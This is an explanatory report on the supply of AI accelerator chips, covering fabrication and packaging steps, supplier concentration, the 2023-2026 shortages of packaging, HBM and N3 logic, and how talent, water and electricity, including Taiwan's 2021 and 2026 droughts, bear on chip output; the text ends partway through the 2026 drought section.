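# Talent, water and electricity as limits on the supply of AI chips

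## How an AI chip is made, and where

An AI accelerator is a chip that trains and runs artificial intelligence models. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known kinds. The companies that design these chips usually send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all advanced AI chips. The memory beside the processor comes mostly from two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung.

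Chip factories, called fabs, need skilled engineers, very pure water and steady electricity. All three are under some strain in Taiwan, which has had droughts and generates most of its electricity from liquefied natural gas (LNG) imported by ship. Whether these strains can slow the growth of AI compute, the total computing power of the accelerators in use, depends a good deal on which stages of manufacturing each input matters for.

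### From blank wafer to finished package

Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell-generation GPU, starts as a wafer, a polished silicon disc 300 mm across on which a fab makes many chips at once. To make wafers, a supplier melts refined silicon, lets it harden into one large crystal and saws it into slices. Five firms sell about 90% of the world's wafers, according to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration along the AI supply chain. The leaders are Shin-Etsu and Sumco of Japan and GlobalWafers of Taiwan.

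At TSMC the wafer enters a cleanroom, a hall where the air is filtered because a speck of dust can ruin a chip, and begins a cycle that repeats for dozens of layers. One machine deposits a thin film over the whole wafer. Another coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects the pattern of one circuit layer onto it. A developer fluid dissolves part of the resist, and an etching machine cuts into the film where the resist is gone. The fab then strips off the rest of the resist, rinses the wafer and starts again with the next film. The lowest layers form the transistors, and the layers above form the wiring that connects them. A wafer goes through many hundreds of operations, and a mistake near the end wastes all the earlier work.

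The finest layers of a chip need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds EUV machines. Inside the machine, a laser vaporises droplets of molten tin, which then give off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm). Air and glass both absorb this light, so the machine keeps it in a vacuum and steers it with mirrors instead of lenses. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), a study by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chipmakers' trade association, reports that one machine has about 100,000 parts from more than 5,000 suppliers.

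Each generation of this manufacturing process is called a node. TSMC names its nodes N5, N3 and N2, with smaller numbers for newer nodes. The numbers once matched a real dimension on the chip, but below about 14 nm they became partly a marketing decision, as the OECD noted in *The chip landscape*. Nodes of 5 nm and below require EUV. The B200 uses a variant of N5, while AMD's MI350 and the seventh generation of Google's TPU use 3 nm, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

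When the last layer is on, the fab tests the wafer to find which chips work. The share that do is the yield, and AI chips start at a disadvantage because they are so large. In the simplest textbook model, where defects fall at random, the yield is

Y = e^(−A·D)

with A the area of the chip and D the number of defects per unit of area. Suppose a fab leaves one defect in every 10 square centimetres. A phone processor of 1 square centimetre then yields 90%. A chip of 8 square centimetres, roughly the size of one B200 logic die, yields 45%. (A die is a single chip cut from the wafer, and a B200 needs two of them.) Designers soften the loss by including spare circuits and switching off the faulty ones, so real yields beat the formula. Outsiders can only estimate by how much: Epoch AI takes its yields from public specifications and analysts' reports, since neither the foundry nor its customers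 disclose them.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and feeds it data, is made separately. The memory maker runs its wafers through much the same cycle of film, light, etch and rinse, then grinds the finished chips thin and stacks them, connected by vertical wires. SK Hynix and Samsung do this mainly in South Korea. Micron, the third supplier, is American and uses Taiwan as a core base for its HBM. *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a survey of the chip industry on the website of Taiwan's diplomatic missions, reports that Micron expects its HBM capacity to grow from about 55,000 wafers a month in 2025 to 85,000 in 2026.

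TSMC combines logic dies and HBM stacks in a packaging plant, using a method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The dies and stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon that carries the wiring between them (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*). The interposer then goes onto a substrate, which connects the package to a circuit board. After final tests, the accelerator goes to a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro. Server assembly is much more spread out than packaging. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) places it in Asia, the United States and countries near the data centres, such as Mexico.

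All this takes months. Epoch AI assumes in its annual model that logic fabrication happens about 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships, and CoWoS packaging about 8 weeks before. Its quarterly estimates use 12 weeks for logic. Either way, if a fab makes fewer logic wafers in January, fewer accelerators reach data centres in the spring.

### Who holds each step

HBM is the only step where the ranking of suppliers has changed much recently. SK Hynix's market share fell from 64% in the second quarter of 2025 to 50% a year later, while Samsung's rose from 15% to 33%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A customer unhappy with one memory maker can try two others, whereas EUV machines have no alternative supplier and CoWoS has hardly any.

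| Step | Share of the world market | Main place of production | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML 100% | Netherlands | Akimitsu |
| Logic at 3–5 nm | TSMC about 90% | Taiwan | Epoch AI |
| HBM, second quarter of 2026 | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | South Korea; Taiwan for Micron | Counterpoint Research |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC about 90% | Taiwan | Akimitsu |

These shares are by company, and a company's fabs are not always in its home country. For CoWoS, however, they are. *Taiwan at the Core* lists seven TSMC advanced packaging plants at the end of 2025, all of them in Taiwan.

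BCG and SIA estimated that Taiwan had 69% of the world's leading-edge logic capacity in 2022 and South Korea had 31%, as Le reported in the *South China Morning Post*. Most people, including Akimitsu, quote an older figure of 92% for Taiwan. That figure comes from 2021 work by BCG and SIA, which used data from about 2019. SIA then put 92% of the world's capacity below 10 nm in Taiwan and the other 8% in South Korea.

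Taiwan's share is even lower under wider definitions of "advanced". TrendForce's *Foundry Capacity Market Share of Advanced Process to Decline in Taiwan, Korea* (2024) lists Taiwan with 66% of foundry capacity at 16 nm and below in 2024, South Korea with 11% and the United States with 10%. The OECD counts all logic capacity below 20 nm, including fabs where Intel makes its own processors. By that count, Taiwan had less than twice the capacity of the United States in September 2025.

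AI accelerators mostly use nodes from 3 to 5 nm, and multiplying two estimates puts Taiwan's share of fabrication at those nodes somewhere between 81% and 90%. TSMC does about 90% of the world's fabrication at those nodes. *Taiwan at the Core* reports that more than 90% of TSMC's total capacity, and a still larger part of its advanced output, was in Taiwan in late 2025. None of the figures above is quite right for AI accelerators, but even 92% is not too high by enough to change the picture much.

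Taiwan's share of advanced foundry capacity will probably fall, but TrendForce has pushed back its forecast of when. In May 2024 it expected the share to drop to 55% by 2027. By December 2025 it expected about 55% in 2030, as reported in SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025), though the two forecasts may define "advanced" differently. Competition at the newest node could also weaken TSMC's dominance. Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC's first, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026).

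### Why so few places make them

BCG and SIA estimated that building an advanced logic or memory fab and running it for ten years costs $30–40 billion, compared with $10–15 billion for an advanced analog fab. The five largest foundries together invested about $75 billion over the five years to 2019, and TSMC alone invested $40.9 billion in 2025. A fab this expensive only pays off if it runs near full capacity, which favours a foundry that can pool orders from many customers, such as TSMC, which had 522 in 2024.

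Bigger fabs also spread the cost of their machines over more wafers. The OECD estimates that the average advanced logic fab can process the equivalent of 72,000 of the older 200 mm wafers a month, against 47,000 for a fab making mature logic. Of the 48 fabs in the OECD's data that can make advanced logic, 96% make nothing else. A fab that makes chips for cars cannot fill in for an N3 fab that has stopped.

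Every wafer also gives engineers more evidence about where defects come from, so a fab that has run more wafers tends to have a better yield. A better yield makes working chips cheaper, which brings in more orders and therefore more wafers. A new entrant can't easily buy this experience. Carpinelli and colleagues, economists at the Bank of Italy, count the know-how needed to reach an economic yield among the main barriers to entry, alongside the price of the fab. TSMC's recent results seem to fit this pattern, though strong demand for AI chips would have helped the market leader anyway. TSMC accounted for more than nine-tenths of the revenue growth among the ten largest foundries in 2025, and Focus Taiwan reported that its share of the foundry market reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026.

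Being close to other firms also helps. TSMC's main sites are in science parks in Hsinchu, Taichung, Chiayi and Kaohsiung, along Taiwan's west coast, with packaging plants and suppliers within a few hours' drive. The company starts production of its new nodes in Taiwan, where it employs nearly 7,000 research staff. Local firms that grew up around the fabs now supply them with vacuum modules and wafer-handling systems. Similar clusters can form elsewhere, but suppliers tend to arrive after the fabs. In *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues (2024) expect makers of materials to follow new fabs to the United States and Europe.

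BCG and SIA put more weight on government money. They estimated that a fab in the United States cost 25–50% more over ten years than one in Asia, and that incentives explained 40–70% of the gap. SIA was asking the US government for such incentives at the time, so the top of that range deserves some suspicion. Even at 70%, almost a third of the gap has other causes. The study also lists what a government has to offer besides cash: reliable power and water, transport, and a skilled workforce at competitive wages. Taiwan could offer all of these when its chip industry was small, but it now has to supply them to an industry many times larger.

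### Interruptions and limits on expansion

Every step needs engineers to tune the machines and trace each drop in yield to its cause. Between steps, the fab rinses residue off the wafer with ultrapure water, which contains almost no particles or ions. The pumps, the cleanroom's fans and the EUV machines need electricity day and night, and an EUV machine's laser alone needs a supply of about one megawatt.

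A shortage of talent, water or electricity can interrupt chip production or limit its expansion. An interruption is a temporary loss of something that a running fab needs. A limit on expansion is whatever sets how fast chipmakers can add capacity. If a burst pipe closes a bakery on Tuesday and it reopens on Wednesday, that is an interruption. If the baker wants to sell twice as many loaves but has to wait eighteen months for a second oven, the oven is the limit on expansion. A spare water tank could help with the burst pipe, but not with the wait for the oven.

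A single input, such as electricity, can limit chip supply in two ways. A failed substation interrupts production at a fab, and a grid without enough capacity for another fab limits expansion, even if the existing fabs have never lost power.

Limits on expansion can reduce output more than interruptions do, although interruptions are more visible. A fab that stops completely for a week loses about 2% of its yearly output, plus any wafers the stoppage spoils. Suppose instead that the industry planned to grow by 30% a year, but a shortage of some input holds growth to 15%. Capacity is then 12% below the plan after one year and 22% below it after two. An interruption would have to last for months to do as much harm. Limits are also slow to lift, since a new fab can take more than five years to bring online, according to Varadarajan and colleagues.

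A shortage often only raises prices. Akimitsu explains, in a discussion of minerals, that when an input's price rises slightly, the product's cost rises by that percentage times the input's share of the cost. The same rule applies to water and power. Their shares are small for AI chips, partly because logic dies are only 13–14% of an accelerator's component cost, by Epoch AI's estimate. If electricity made up a tenth of the cost of a logic die and its price doubled, the accelerator's component cost would rise by about 1.4%. A chipmaker with full order books would pay that and keep producing. It stops production, or delays its next fab, when it can't get enough water, power or engineers at any price.

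## The AI chip shortage of 2023 to 2026

AI chips have been scarce since 2023. Demand for accelerators rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and although chipmakers have raised output every year, they have not caught up. The shortage came from a limit on how fast they could expand production, not from an interruption to it.

The main bottleneck in AI chip production was CoWoS packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, then HBM for the rest of 2025. In 2026, logic wafers on TSMC's N3 node also ran short, and the supply of packaging tightened again.

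### How Epoch AI estimates who uses what

Neither TSMC nor the memory makers publish how much of their capacity goes into AI accelerators, so outsiders have to work it out. The calculation in Epoch AI's *Methodology* covers four American designers: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. Epoch AI first estimates how many of each chip they sold in a quarter. It multiplies that by the amount of each component in one chip, allows for chips that fail along the way, and divides by the world's supply:

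share = (chips × component per chip ÷ yield) ÷ world supply

Epoch AI also allows for the weeks between manufacture and sale by counting 77% of the logic, and two-thirds of the packaging and HBM, in the quarter before the sale. It then adds chips that Nvidia and AMD made but had not sold. These include 600,000–700,000 of Nvidia's H20 GPUs, left in inventory when the United States restricted their sale to China in April 2025.

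Epoch AI estimates the supply of logic from TSMC's revenue. TSMC earned about $8.0 billion from 3 nm wafers in the fourth quarter of 2025. At $20,000 a wafer, that is 400,000 wafers, and if TSMC has 90% of the market, world output was about 445,000. Epoch AI bases its estimate for CoWoS on analysts' reports of TSMC's capacity. It measures HBM in dollars, starting from Micron's estimates of the size of the market.

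By this method, the four designers used about 90% of the world's HBM in 2025, 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity and only 10% of advanced logic wafers (3–5 nm). Another annual estimate published by Epoch AI, with a longer lag for logic, put their share at over 90% for CoWoS and about 12% for logic. The designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase.

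The annual figures are more reliable than the quarterly ones, which depend heavily on the assumed lags. As a rough check, TSMC said in its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that AI accelerators made up a "high-teens" percentage of its 2025 revenue of $122 billion, or $21–23 billion. Epoch AI's estimates for logic and packaging total only $15.3 billion. Some of the gap must come from designers that Epoch AI doesn't track, and TSMC may define accelerators more broadly. Still, AI's true share of logic in 2025 was probably somewhat above 10%, which was far below its share of packaging or memory.

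### Packaging, then memory

TSMC could process 13,000–16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 35,000–40,000 a year later. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers still used 98% of this capacity in the fourth quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Nvidia's move to Blackwell probably made the shortage worse, because Blackwell needed a newer version of CoWoS that had poor yields until a mask change fixed the problem in late 2024. Each packaging failure wastes the logic dies and HBM as well as packaging capacity.

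TSMC then nearly doubled its packaging capacity again, to 65,000–75,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. The designers' share fell to 83% in the second quarter of that year and stayed in the mid-80s. Packaging capacity probably grew this quickly because it is cheaper to expand than wafer fabrication. TSMC spends only 10–20% of its capital budget on packaging, testing, mask making and a few smaller items combined.

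By contrast, the four designers' share of the world's HBM supply rose, from 64–68% through 2024 to 92% in the third quarter of 2025 and 97% in the fourth. The HBM market almost doubled over those two years, from $18 billion to $35 billion, but Nvidia's purchases nearly tripled. Its B300 carries 288 GB of HBM, compared with 80 GB on the H100, so even a constant number of GPUs would have needed far more memory.

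American export controls hid the problem for a while. Chinese companies bought large amounts of HBM until the controls took effect at the end of December 2024, and Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks that month. American designers could then buy the HBM that would have gone to Chinese companies, but this one-time gain was gone by the second half of 2025.

Memory makers can make more HBM by making less ordinary DRAM, the working memory in phones, PCs and servers. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, estimate that HBM takes about three times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM for the same number of bits. They expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4, the generation arriving in 2026. Memory makers used to accept this because HBM had much better margins. By March 2026 the price of ordinary DRAM had risen so much that its margins were close to or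 above those of HBM, so a customer who wants more HBM will probably have to pay more for it.

Weak sales of phones and PCs would free enough wafers to meet only part of the demand for HBM, because HBM needs three to four times as many wafers per bit as the DRAM in those devices. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free DRAM equal to nearly 80% of 2026 HBM demand, measured in bits. If the same wafers were used to make HBM, they would supply only 20–27% of that demand, and shipments are expected to fall by 10–15%, not 25%.

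In May 2026 Epoch AI described all three HBM suppliers as effectively sold out and expected the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers reportedly wanted the memory badly enough to offer to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines. But that money can't by itself supply the engineers and electricity that the South Korean memory makers need.

### Logic turns from a soft limit into a hard one

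Advanced logic was never plentiful in 2024 and 2025, since fabs were busy making chips for phones, PCs and network equipment, but AI companies could still get more of it by outbidding other customers. A buyer that already uses nearly all of the supply can gain little this way. If AI uses a share *s* of the supply, pushing out every other buyer would let its use grow by (1 − *s*) ÷ *s*. Any further growth has to wait for new capacity.

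| Component | AI's share of supply | Growth possible if AI took all the rest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS, first quarter of 2025 | 99% | 1% | Epoch AI |
| HBM, fourth quarter of 2025 | 97% | 3% | Epoch AI |
| Logic at 3–5 nm, 2025 | 10% | 900% | Epoch AI |
| N3 logic, 2026 | just under 60% | about 70% | Chiam and colleagues |
| N3 logic, 2027 | 86% | 16% | Chiam and colleagues |

At a share of 10%, the four designers could have doubled their use of logic by taking one in nine of everyone else's wafers. They could also afford the extra wafers. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) reported that the price of N3 wafers was expected to rise 15% in the second half of 2026. That rise would add only about 2% to the component cost of an accelerator.

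TSMC doesn't auction its manufacturing capacity, however. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (April 2026), its chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company does not "play favorites among our customers". But Chiam and colleagues think AI customers are getting clear priority because they buy large, expensive chips and order years ahead.

TSMC's revenue is at least consistent with that. Its high-performance computing segment, which includes AI accelerators, grew from about $18.5 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025 to $31.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Smartphone revenue fell from $10.8 billion to $9.8 billion over the same period. But higher memory prices were also hurting phone sales, so some of those wafers may have become available without anyone outbidding a phone maker.

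In 2026 the main accelerator families all moved towards N3. Nvidia's Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, uses it, as do Amazon's Trainium3, Google's seventh-generation TPU and many of the processors and network chips that surround them in a data centre. Chiam and colleagues therefore expect AI to take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They write for SemiAnalysis, which sells research on chip supply and has something to gain from a dramatic shortage, and the shares come from the firm's own models. However, its wafer counts hold up fairly well against Epoch AI's independent estimates of TSMC's 3 nm shipments in 2025, which were only 4–13% higher.

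The jump from 10% to 60% exaggerates how fast AI's use of logic grew. Epoch AI counts only accelerators and compares them with all 3–5 nm wafers. SemiAnalysis also counts the surrounding chips and compares the total with N3 wafers alone, which made up about 37% of 3–5 nm wafers in 2025. If TSMC had made all the 2025 accelerators on N3, they would have used about 27% of N3 wafers. The rest of the increase comes from growing demand and the extra chips that SemiAnalysis includes.

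### What a few phone wafers would buy

Chiam and colleagues also calculated what AI companies would gain if phone sales weakened. They estimated smartphone makers' N3 orders for 2026 at 437,000 wafers. That is about two and a half months of TSMC's N3 output at the 160,000–175,000 wafers a month that TechNode reported for the second quarter.

Moving 5% of those orders to AI would free 21,850 wafers. Chiam and colleagues estimate that this is enough for about 0.1 million more Rubin GPUs or 0.3 million more seventh-generation TPUs. Moving 25% would give about 0.7 million GPUs or 1.5 million TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Google received about 310,000 of these TPUs in the first quarter of 2026, so the 5% shift would add roughly one more quarter of TPU supply at that pace.

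The Rubin figures look low, because they imply about six GPUs per wafer in the 25% case. A wafer has room for around 60 dies of 8 square centimetres, and a Rubin needs two dies of about that size. Even with a yield of 45%, a wafer would produce enough dies for 13 or 14 GPUs. SemiAnalysis may have set aside part of the wafers for the other N3 chips that go with each GPU.

However many extra GPUs are made, they also need memory and packaging. Each Rubin has as much HBM as a B300. AI designers already take 97% of the world's HBM, so the memory for another 100,000 GPUs has to come from new production or from supply meant for another company's accelerators.

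Packaging may also be scarce. In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues thought the shortage of CoWoS, TSMC's packaging method, was easing. They noted that TSMC had no reason to build more CoWoS capacity than its supply of N3 wafers could fill, and that customers could turn to outside packaging firms or to Intel's rival method, EMIB. But in July Wei told analysts that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth" (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). He welcomed Intel's competition because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. Wei's account is later and first-hand, so packaging probably did become a limit again.

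### Why TSMC could not simply add wafers

The immediate obstacle is cleanroom space. TSMC can't install a machine until it has a finished cleanroom, and Wei says a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full output. In January he told investors that the 2026 budget would add "almost none" to supply that year and only a little in 2027. Most of the capacity it pays for would arrive in 2028 and 2029.

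TSMC had finished constructing its second Arizona fab by January 2026, but it expects volume production there only in the third quarter of 2027. It needs the months in between to move in and install machines and get the process to work.

With delays this long, chip supply in 2026 depended on decisions made several years earlier, when TSMC was cautious. Its disclosures in January 2026 imply that capital spending fell slightly in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, from about $33 billion a year in 2021 and 2022 to about $30 billion in 2023 and $29.8 billion in 2024. Spending passed its earlier peak only in 2025, when it reached $40.9 billion. Chiam and colleagues conclude that the AI boom caught TSMC "flat-footed".

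That seems fair, although TSMC had reasons to be cautious. A half-empty fab loses money, and customers in a shortage tend to ask for more than they will need. Wei joked in July that each customer tells him the truth about its demand, but "all the truth together is not a truth". In January he had said he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that investing carelessly would be a "big disaster" for TSMC. He questioned the cloud companies about their returns before raising the budget, and by July TSMC was checking on data centre construction to make sure its chips would not end up in a warehouse.

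TSMC's investment practice also limited N3 capacity. The company normally builds a node up to a target capacity, then puts new money into the next node. It announced an exception for N3 in April 2026, more than three years after the node had entered production. A fab started then could not add to supply in 2026.

TSMC also has to wait for machines. In April Wei said the company was trying to "pull in all the equipment as we can", meaning to get deliveries earlier than planned. In July chief financial officer Wendell Huang said TSMC reserves machines well in advance and did not "foresee any bottlenecks" to its expansion plans. But on the same call Wei said that testers, which check finished chips, were in short supply and that TSMC was now paying inflated prices for its tools. By October Huang described the supply of equipment as tight, though he repeated that TSMC had planned ahead with its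 suppliers.

### Spending and construction through 2026

TSMC began 2026 with a capital budget of $52–56 billion, moved to the top of that range in April and raised the budget to $60–64 billion in July. It kept that range in October, according to 张's Chinese account and transcript of the third-quarter call in *台积电法说会*. The midpoint is 52% above 2025 spending. Capacity will grow by less, because tools have become more expensive and N2 capacity costs substantially more to build than the same amount of N3 capacity.

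Wei said in October that TSMC had nearly 20 fabs under construction. The plan for the next few years is 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and another five or six abroad. For N3 there are four new fabs:

- one in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, due to start volume production in the first half of 2027
- the second Arizona fab, due in the third quarter of 2027
- another in Tainan, announced in October and due in the first half of 2028
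- one in Japan, due in 2028

TSMC also expects to more than double its N2 output in 2027, which should draw some phone chips away from N3.

Until these fabs open, TSMC is increasing output from its existing ones. It converts N5 machines to N3 work in Tainan, and Chiam and colleagues report that it sends some N3 process steps to other fabs. They expected this to push N3 output above 100% of nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. TSMC is also closing two old fabs that use smaller wafers and will use the space for leading-edge work. It has discussed using capacity at Terafab, a chip factory planned by Elon Musk, a customer, on the condition that TSMC runs the fab. This suggests that TSMC is short of cleanroom space.

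Orders for machines appear to have grown even faster than the budget. At an industry fair in September, Wei said that estimates of equipment purchases had nearly doubled within two quarters, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Expansion Fails to Meet AI Demand* (2026). The article is a second-hand summary and gets Wei's job title wrong, so the figure may be unreliable. Investors expect the spending to continue. In October, forecasts of TSMC's 2027 budget averaged $75 billion, and the investment bank UBS expected $90 billion.

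Citing supply chain sources, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that N3, N2 and CoWoS capacity was all still short in September. In July, an analyst had suggested to Wei that demand for chips at 3 nm and below was 30–50% above what TSMC could supply. Wei would not give a number, but he called the gap "very big" and expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030, perhaps with a dip along the way.

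### Whether water, power or staff were to blame

In the 2026 calls, TSMC's managers explained the shortage by citing demand, the time it takes to build a fab and, later in the year, equipment. TSMC did not name talent, water or electricity as a cause.

Of the three, electricity came closest to limiting the supply of AI chips. In January, an analyst asked whether data centres would have enough power for all the new chips, and Wei replied, "I worry about the electricity in Taiwan first". He wanted enough of it to expand "without any limitation". His concern was about future fabs, and in the same call he said the bottleneck was TSMC's wafer supply. In April, with conflict in the Middle East threatening Taiwan's fuel imports, Huang said the government had secured enough LNG through at least May and that TSMC expected no near-term disruption.

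Staffing came up only when Brett Simpson of Arete Research said he had heard that TSMC was struggling to develop enough engineers in Taiwan and the United States, and asked how large the shortage was. Wei answered at length about construction times and productivity but did not address the engineers. He may have been avoiding the subject or lost track of the second half of a long question. Nobody mentioned water in the January and July calls.

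Chiam and colleagues say a lack of cleanroom space limits the memory makers, as it does TSMC. Epoch AI attributes the HBM shortage to fast-growing demand from American chip designers. Neither mentions water, power or staff as a limit on making the chips.

Earnings calls are imperfect evidence because managers use them to reassure investors. They are fairly convincing about the fabs already running, since output and revenue kept rising and a serious loss of power or water would have been hard to hide. They are weaker evidence about construction, because TSMC's "two to three years" can include time spent waiting for builders, permits or a grid connection, and the company does not break it down. But the low spending of 2023 and 2024 would have left N3 in short supply in 2026 even if every site had had all the water, power and engineers it could use.

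## Taiwan's droughts of 2021 and 2026

In 2021, Taiwan had its worst drought in more than half a century. The winter of 2025–26 was western Taiwan's driest in 75 years. TSMC reported no lost production in either drought. Both times, the government protected the fabs' water supply by giving farms less water, and rain came before the reservoirs were empty.

### How a fab uses water

A fab rinses a wafer after most etching, cleaning and polishing steps, because leftover chemicals or particles would spoil the next layer. Tap water would leave mineral spots as it dried, and its metal ions, such as sodium, can change how a transistor switches. So fabs rinse with ultrapure water, which they make on site from city water.

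Filters and activated carbon first remove grit, chlorine and much of the organic matter. Pumps then push the water through reverse-osmosis membranes, which hold back most of the dissolved salt, and ion-exchange resins capture nearly all the rest. Ultraviolet lamps break up traces of organic matter, and finer filters catch the last particles. Engineers check the water's purity by measuring its electrical resistance, since water conducts mainly through its ions. The finished water must keep circulating through the fab because bacteria grow in standing water.

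Newer nodes tend to need more water per wafer. Their chips have more layers, with more cleaning steps between them, and a particle too small to matter at an older node can ruin a chip at a newer one. EUV lithography offsets part of the increase, since one EUV exposure can replace several exposures, and the rinses that follow them, on older machines.

Much of the used rinse water is still fairly clean, so fabs recycle it. TSMC sorts its wastewater into 38 streams by content and concentration, according to its *Alliance for Water Stewardship (AWS) Report*. In general, lightly contaminated water can go back to the start of purification, while cooling towers can use dirtier water. In September 2025 a TSMC speaker said the company's new 300 mm fabs recover more than 90% of their water, according to a translation on the industry forum SemiWiki. At 90%, a fab uses each litre about ten times on average.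 But a fab that already recycles this much has few easy ways left to save water in a drought.

### TSMC's water use, and one accelerator's

TSMC used 129 million cubic metres of water in 2024, or about 350,000 cubic metres a day, up from 114 million in 2023. This includes city water and reclaimed water, which is wastewater cleaned at a treatment plant for reuse, but not water recycled inside a fab. Reclaimed water replaced 17% of TSMC's supply in 2024 and, according to TSMC, 18% of the supply at its Taiwanese fabs in 2025.

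Huang's *Water Nexus* puts the recycled share of water used in chipmaking at only 3.2%. This seems inconsistent with TSMC's recovery rate, unless the figure counts only recycled water bought from outside.

TSMC also reports its water use per wafer layer, meaning one pass of a 300 mm wafer through lithography and the steps around it. It used 161 litres per layer in 2024, down from 176 in 2023. Its target for 2024 was 2.7% below the 2010 level, but its use was 14.3% above that level.

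TSMC blamed the economic cycle, which had made fab utilization unstable in the first half of 2024. This is plausible, because a fab's cooling and purification systems run whether or not the fab is full, so a slump raises water use per wafer. The fall from 2023 also fits this explanation. But the slump may not explain everything. In 2025, when demand was strong, water use per layer was 65% below its baseline at one part of TSMC's Fab 14 and 51% above its baseline at another, though the comparison is rough because the baselines come from different years.

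The water behind one accelerator's logic dies is

litres per accelerator = litres per layer × layers ÷ accelerators per wafer

For Nvidia's B200, the estimate needs these assumptions:

- 161 litres per layer, TSMC's average for 2024 (advanced nodes may need more)
- 80 layers, roughly right for a 5 nm process
- 60 dies per wafer, of which 45% work, with two dies in each B200

A wafer then takes about 12,900 litres of water and yields enough dies for 13 or 14 B200 accelerators, so the logic in each one takes about 950 litres. If spare circuits raise the yield to 80%, this falls to about 540 litres.

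Making the HBM could well take more water than that, since the memory dies in an accelerator have several times the area of its logic dies. But most HBM is made in South Korea, so most of that water doesn't come from Taiwan's reservoirs.

The price of water hardly matters to TSMC. If a drought forced it to pay $20 a tonne, far more than tap water costs in Taiwan, the 12.9 tonnes it uses per wafer would cost $258, about 1% of the $20,000 price of a 3 nm wafer.

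### The drought of 2021

Typhoons bring much of Taiwan's rain. In 2020, for the first time in 56 years, none made landfall, according to Interconnected Risks' *Taiwan drought*. The reservoirs never properly refilled, and some later fell below 5% of capacity.

The government cut water to farmers first, stopping irrigation on roughly a fifth of Taiwan's irrigated farmland and compensating the growers. Farming uses far more water in Taiwan than industry does, so leaving paddies idle frees a lot of water for other users.

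TSMC trucked in water from the south of the island. From February to May it said repeatedly that the drought had not affected production (Barrett, 2021, *Taiwan’s drought is exposing just how much water chipmakers like TSMC use*). Households in and around Taichung, where TSMC also has fabs, went without running water two days a week, according to the Taipei Times (2021).

By 20 May the two Baoshan reservoirs, which supply the science park in Hsinchu, were about 4% full. Hsinchu County planned to cut off water to homes two days a week if less than 100 mm of rain fell on the catchment by the end of the month (SETN's *竹縣水情吃緊 若轉紅燈將實施分區供5停2*). The science parks in Hsinchu and Taichung would have been exempt, but DW reported that they faced a 17% cut in water use if no rain fell by 1 June.

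A 17% cut would probably have been hard to absorb. In 2026 Taiwan's Water Resources Agency estimated that industry could save at most 7% without harming production. A fab that normally takes 20,000 tonnes a day would have had to get the other 10% elsewhere, which is 2,000 tonnes, or a hundred 20-tonne truckloads, every day.

A weather front brought rain to Taiwan in the last week of May, and the government shelved the tighter rationing due on 1 June. More rain followed, some of it from Tropical Storm Choi-Wan. By 23 June the Baoshan reservoirs had risen from a low of 3% to 77%, the Taipei Times reported.

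TSMC almost certainly lost little or no output. Its revenue rose in every quarter of 2021, which would have been difficult if its fabs had stood idle for long. That growth could hide small losses, though, and TSMC had an interest in saying that all was well. It had to pay for the trucks, but farmers and households bore much more of the burden. The drought also reduced hydroelectric output, which Interconnected Risks links to power cuts that affected industry, so the drought could still have indirectly disrupted a fab that had enough water.

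Farmers were short of water again in 2023, mainly in the south. The Zengwen reservoir near Tainan was at 11% of capacity in April, while TSMC was building its newest fab nearby. Yang Kuanwei, a tomato farmer, complained that officials were diverting water from farms that barely had enough (WVTF's *Taiwan makes tough decisions as it faces its worst drought* (2023)). Zhang Meixue, who heads a local farmers' association, raised ducks in her flooded rice paddy until it dried out, then tried growing flowers to attract tourists (Michigan Public's *Epic drought in Taiwan pits farmers against high-tech factories for water* (2023)).

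### The drought of 2026

The government acted earlier in the 2026 drought than it had in 2021. From June 2025 it moved water between regions, controlled releases from dams and tightened irrigation. The winter was even drier than expected. Agriculture minister Chen Junne-jih told legislators in March 2026 that Hsinchu and neighbouring Miaoli had received only about 10% of their usual rainfall over three months, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

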